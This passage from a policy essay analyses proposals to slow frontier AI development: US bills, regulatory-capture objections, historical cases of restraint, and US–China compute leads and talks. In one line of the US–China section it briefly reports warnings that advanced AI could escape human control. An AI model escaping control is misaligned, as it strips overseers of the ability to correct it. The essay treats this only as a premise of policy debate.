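By mid-September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). A bipartisan House draft from June would have barred states for three years from enforcing their own AI laws. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

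Bipartisan Senate talks on a safety bill looked like the best chance for action in 2026, but the negotiators disagreed over how far to go (Gold 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). On September 29, the day of the White House accord, Republican senators blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill that would have made reviews of frontier models mandatory. One senator can usually stop a fast-tracked bill by objecting, so the defeat doesn't show how a full vote would have gone.

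Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further by pausing AI development and banning superintelligence. One way to enforce a temporary pause, suggested by the AI Futures Project, is to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. They could still earn money from existing models but would have no compute left for training.

Other Democrats have proposed creating a framework for catastrophic risks and making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Easier lawsuits would make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, though a company can't pay more than it is worth.

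### The objection that rules protect the biggest companies

Many critics, including Cory Doctorow, a writer who campaigns against technology monopolies, suspect that the leading companies want regulation because it would protect them from competition. David Sacks made this charge after Amodei's first essay. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the companies to drug makers that design an approval process too expensive for generic manufacturers. It also warns that letting the government block models could restrict open-source AI. Karpf notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

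The basic worry is sound, because a fixed cost hurts small companies most. If each safety review cost $50 million, a start-up with $200 million would have to spend a quarter of its money on one. Anthropic took in $50 million in revenue about every six and a half hours in the third quarter of 2026.

The three designs also differ in whom they would hurt. A start-up with few customers couldn't spend 70 percent of its compute on serving them, so that requirement would need an exception for newcomers. A waiting period that covers only models with significantly greater capabilities would mainly hold back the leaders and could help others catch up. Exempting small developers would help in either case, and Amodei would require tests only for models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. But a start-up that wants to challenge the leaders would eventually exceed that amount, and it would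 face the strictest rules just as it became a serious competitor.

AI companies have often resisted regulation, and its supporters can cite this as evidence that strict rules don't mainly help big companies. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. According to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, Anthropic first opposed the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though it wasn't certain. But opposition to a particular bill is weak evidence, because a company can fight a rule that someone else wrote and still want one that it helped write.

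Amodei's position on lawsuits is better evidence against the charge, at least in his case. He says obeying a new AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes, and Mowshowitz strongly agrees. A company seeking shelter from the law would be more likely to ask for immunity.

Some of the companies' strongest critics want more regulation, so people can suspect regulatory capture without opposing every rule. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026)). In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but still propose a way to structure safety talks. The risk of capture is a stronger argument against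 an exemption, which would let companies settle the terms among themselves, than against a law that Congress debates in public.

A rule that protects the leading companies could also make AI safer. Gan's simulation and the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues both imply that a race with fewer companies is less dangerous. If they are right, keeping newcomers out might reduce the risk of catastrophe, though customers would probably pay higher prices and a few companies would hold more power.

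## Whether capitalism or any rivalry is the cause

A law that slows AI companies would still leave them privately owned and seeking profit, which some critics think is the source of the problem. In a 2024 article for the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, the journalist Garrison Lovely described trillion-dollar companies trying to make AI more powerful and profitable, opposed by civil society groups whose values often conflict with profit. "In short," he wrote, "it's capitalism versus humanity." Others answer that rivals under pressure would race under any economic system, so state laboratories would race too if they replaced companies.

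### What each side claims

The case against capitalism is that whoever owns the chips and the models keeps the income from them, so a company that expects AI to replace a lot of paid labor has an enormous incentive to build it quickly. An official in a planned economy could order the same data centers but wouldn't get rich from them. A government also has to worry about losing public support if AI causes mass unemployment. Karpf likewise blames companies' race for market share and investors' money, though he looks to regulation to change it.

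The argument for blaming rivalry in general, rather than capitalism, is that officials also compete for budgets and prestige, and governments for military power. Even A. Nobody, whose essay has capitalism in its title, thinks competition between nations would lead to the same result, only more slowly.

So both sides can agree that capitalism speeds up AI, but they disagree about how much of the race would remain without it. In Gan's simulation, a profit-seeking company with no rivals would choose the same slow pace that a common rule would set, which suggests that rivalry does more than the profit motive to create the race. But that company would still ignore the harm to people outside the industry. A government might take that harm into account, though the Soviet government often didn't.

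### Racing without shareholders

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet government then secretly expanded its own program, which had no shareholders or customers but came to employ tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Matthew Meselson and colleagues established the cause in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), after the Soviet Union had collapsed and they could interview the victims' families. Most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away, and the wind had blown that way on April 2.

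The treaty had no inspectors, and a vaccine factory can look much like a weapons factory. The Americans had stopped, but Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the Soviet program who later moved to the United States, said that he and his colleagues hadn't believed it, so the Soviet Union was still competing against them.

This is strong evidence that a dangerous race can happen without capitalism. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because weapons makers work mainly for governments under any economic system.

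State and market motives are harder to separate in China. The goal of the government's 2017 AI plan is to make the country a world leader by 2030, and in 2024 the government and state-owned banks set up a fund of about $47 billion for the chip industry. But companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also want customers and profits, so nobody can observe what the Chinese state would do without a market.

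The state can also slow AI development or speed it up. Since 2023, Chinese companies have needed a security assessment before offering many kinds of chatbot to the public. But Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China's government can more easily override worries about job losses or intellectual property.

### How DuPont came to support a ban

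Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed limits for years but began supporting an international limit in 1986. The following year, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFCs by half, and they later agreed to ban them.

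In early March 1988, DuPont's chairman was still telling senators that the evidence didn't justify drastic cuts in CFCs. Within three weeks, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the Northern Hemisphere, the company promised to stop making them.

DuPont could afford to stop making CFCs, which brought in only about 2 percent of its sales. It was also developing substitutes that it could sell at higher prices once everyone had to give up CFCs. In *There's Money in the Air* (1997), James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued that this prospect influenced the company's strategy. A rule for American producers alone would have shifted business to foreign ones, while an international rule created a market for the substitutes. DuPont was seeking profit both before and after it changed its position.

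The protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch.

Anyone with the right instruments can detect CFCs in the air. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Some people had been cheating for years. Scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the discovery.

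### Scientists who held back

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked their colleagues to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous microbes. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions, such as using weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the laboratory.

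The pause worked without inspectors, partly because the field was small and most of the scientists depended on public grants and wanted to publish their results. It couldn't bind anyone working in secret. Soviet scientists attended the conference at a time when their government was starting to apply genetic engineering to weapons.

Grace lists other valuable technologies that people seem to have developed much more slowly than they could have, for reasons of safety or ethics. One is human genetic modification, which she points out hardly any countries pursue, even though it might make them more competitive and there is no explicit agreement between them.

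The best-known exception came in China in 2018, when the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The US Congress has prevented regulators from considering trials of the technique since 2015. But this restraint may not last, because by 2025 the American start-up Preventive had raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

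Grace argues from her examples that people make real choices about technology and that economic forces are weaker than many assume. Her list can't show how often restraint succeeds, because she looked specifically for cases of it, but it is evidence against the claim that anything profitable will inevitably get built at full speed.

| | Who bore the cost | What outsiders could check | Substitutes | How long restraint lasted |
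|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | People near the laboratories, who didn't know the risk | Almost nothing | Nuclear weapons, as a deterrent | It never began; the program ran for about 20 years after the treaty |
| Montreal Protocol | Producers, consumers and rich countries' taxpayers | Gases in the air; production and trade | Yes, often from the same companies | Since the late 1980s |
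| Asilomar | Scientists who delayed their work | Publications and grant-funded laboratories | Safer experiments | About seven months, then strict rules for several years |
| Editing human embryos | Families with inherited diseases; researchers | Licensed clinics, but not secret work | Screening embryos, for most families | Until now, with known exceptions |

### How close these cases are to AI

AI differs most from these cases in the profit at stake. There was no recombinant DNA industry in 1974, and DuPont could survive losing its CFC business. Anthropic and OpenAI earn almost all their revenue from AI and have signed compute contracts that assume rapid growth. Google and Meta are closer to DuPont's position because they have large advertising businesses.

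If AI companies slowed down together, customers could keep using the existing models, which are the closest thing to a substitute for more dangerous ones. DuPont's customers needed a replacement for a banned chemical, but AI customers wouldn't have to buy anything new, so a slowdown wouldn't give AI companies a comparable new source of income.

The number of actors is more encouraging, because a handful of companies in two countries train nearly all the most capable models. The Montreal Protocol eventually needed almost every country to join.

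AI falls somewhere between CFCs and biological weapons in how easily outsiders can check compliance. A giant data center is hard to hide because of its size and electricity use. But a satellite can't show whether the chips inside are serving customers or training a new model, just as an outside view of a Soviet factory couldn't show what it was making. An agreement on AI would therefore need inspectors with access to the companies or some technical way to monitor the chips.

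The cases suggest that rivalry is the more basic cause and that profit makes it stronger. The Soviet Union raced even though it had no private companies, and companies gave up CFCs under capitalism. Public ownership could still help by freeing developers from investors and creditors. Merging the American companies into one project would end the race between them, but that project would still have a rival in China.

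### How far the United States can slow down alone

Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as American companies are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). If American companies slow by more, China could pull ahead. He expects the Chinese projects to run alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, he writes, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

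Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what a lead in AI would consist of. One country might have the model that is best at mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories. Drones need minerals, factories and trained crews as well as AI. He also points out that Amodei is inconsistent in warning that advanced AI could escape human control while assuming it would obey the Chinese government. A huge American lead could itself be dangerous if Chinese leaders acted, perhaps against Taiwan, before it became permanent.

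Estimates of the American lead over China depend on what they measure. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 162 on the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities when it came out in October 2026. The first American model to exceed that score had appeared six months earlier, according to a reply on the forum page *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026). The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Neither figure includes models that companies have not released.

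These estimates are a problem for Amodei's plan. If the lead is six months and a slowdown can't last longer than that, the United States can't gain the extra year or two he hopes for if it acts alone. Keeping advanced chips from China, as he proposes, could lengthen the lead.

The American advantage in compute is much larger. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. The gap in chip production is even wider. The Decoder reports that an analysis cited by Anthropic puts the Chinese chipmaker Huawei at only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

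Parrack argues that this makes pacing possible without losing the lead. With 3.5 times the compute, an American company might do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese one with equally good models. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes that research speed grows with the square root of compute. Suppose the American company starts six months ahead. In a year at full speed, it would make progress that would take the Chinese company almost 23 months, and its lead would grow to about 17 months. It could give up nearly 11 months of that progress and still be six months ahead. To match the Chinese company's speed, it would need only about 29 percent of its current research compute.

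On this reasoning, each month of a halt shortens the lead, but pacing need not shorten it. With nine units of compute for every one in China, the United States would also have far more left for other purposes. If China put half its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China would have 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

However, Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones, which should be pulling away if compute matters this much. The Decoder reports that Anthropic partly attributes this to smuggled chips and the use of American compute in foreign data centers. Companies can also copy a rival's abilities by training on its models' answers, or steal the models. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which means accepting a gap of one or two years while spending about a decade catching up in chip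 production.

Copying weakens the case for racing as well. A lead is of little use if theft can quickly erase it, and Parrack suggests using a slower pace to improve security. A follower that depends on American advances would also have less to copy if the Americans slowed down. The argument for pacing would be much weaker if export controls failed, or if China pooled its compute in one project while American companies kept theirs separate.

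Parrack also questions how much speed the United States would lose. Failed training runs, pauses after security failures and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might have prevented some of them.

### Pause first or negotiate first

The AI Futures Project wants a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead, and Lifland writes that this probably requires an agreement with China. The group proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the United States tried to slow China down.

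Amodei's objection that a pause could let authoritarian states build AI first applies most strongly to a long halt that China doesn't join. A short halt would leave most of the US lead intact, and Abu Baker argues that the United States could slow down for a month without much risk of losing first place.

But agreements take time. The first American-Soviet talks on limiting nuclear missiles lasted two and a half years, and a pause that long would use up the whole lead, even by the longer estimate. The early pause therefore makes most sense as a way to open negotiations, with a set date for reviewing it.

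China would also need a reason to agree. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that it won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a deal that binds both countries. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because export controls protect the lead that lets American companies slow down, but a promise to keep China behind gives China little reason to slow down too.

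### What Chinese officials say and what the talks cover

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). The foreign ministry also rejected his call for curbs (ABC News, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). An editorial in the state-backed newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (quoted in The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI*, 2026).

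The newspaper also interviewed Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, who comments on technology policy, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article from the same newspaper that People's Daily reprinted, also attributed his proposals to competitive concerns. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders would accept in private, though they reflect the official position well. They objected mostly to Amodei's motives and the restrictions on China, and these objections do not rule out a slowdown on equal terms.

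Despite the criticism, the two governments discussed AI later that month during trade consultations in the United States. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. A commerce ministry spokesperson called the talks their first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

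The Chinese and US governments then agreed to set up a communication channel and to continue discussing AI's risks and benefits, with another round of talks due in November, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel as a hotline for reporting incidents.

In mid-November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called for international cooperation on governing AI and said the Chinese and US governments were in contact about a possible summit, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). On November 17, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still expected talks that month to cover the safety of advanced AI. He wanted a channel for each side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks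 Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A hotline can help contain an accident, but neither country can use it to check how fast the other is developing AI. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their own hotline in June 1963. They signed a treaty restricting nuclear tests that August, but didn't agree to limit their missiles until 1972.
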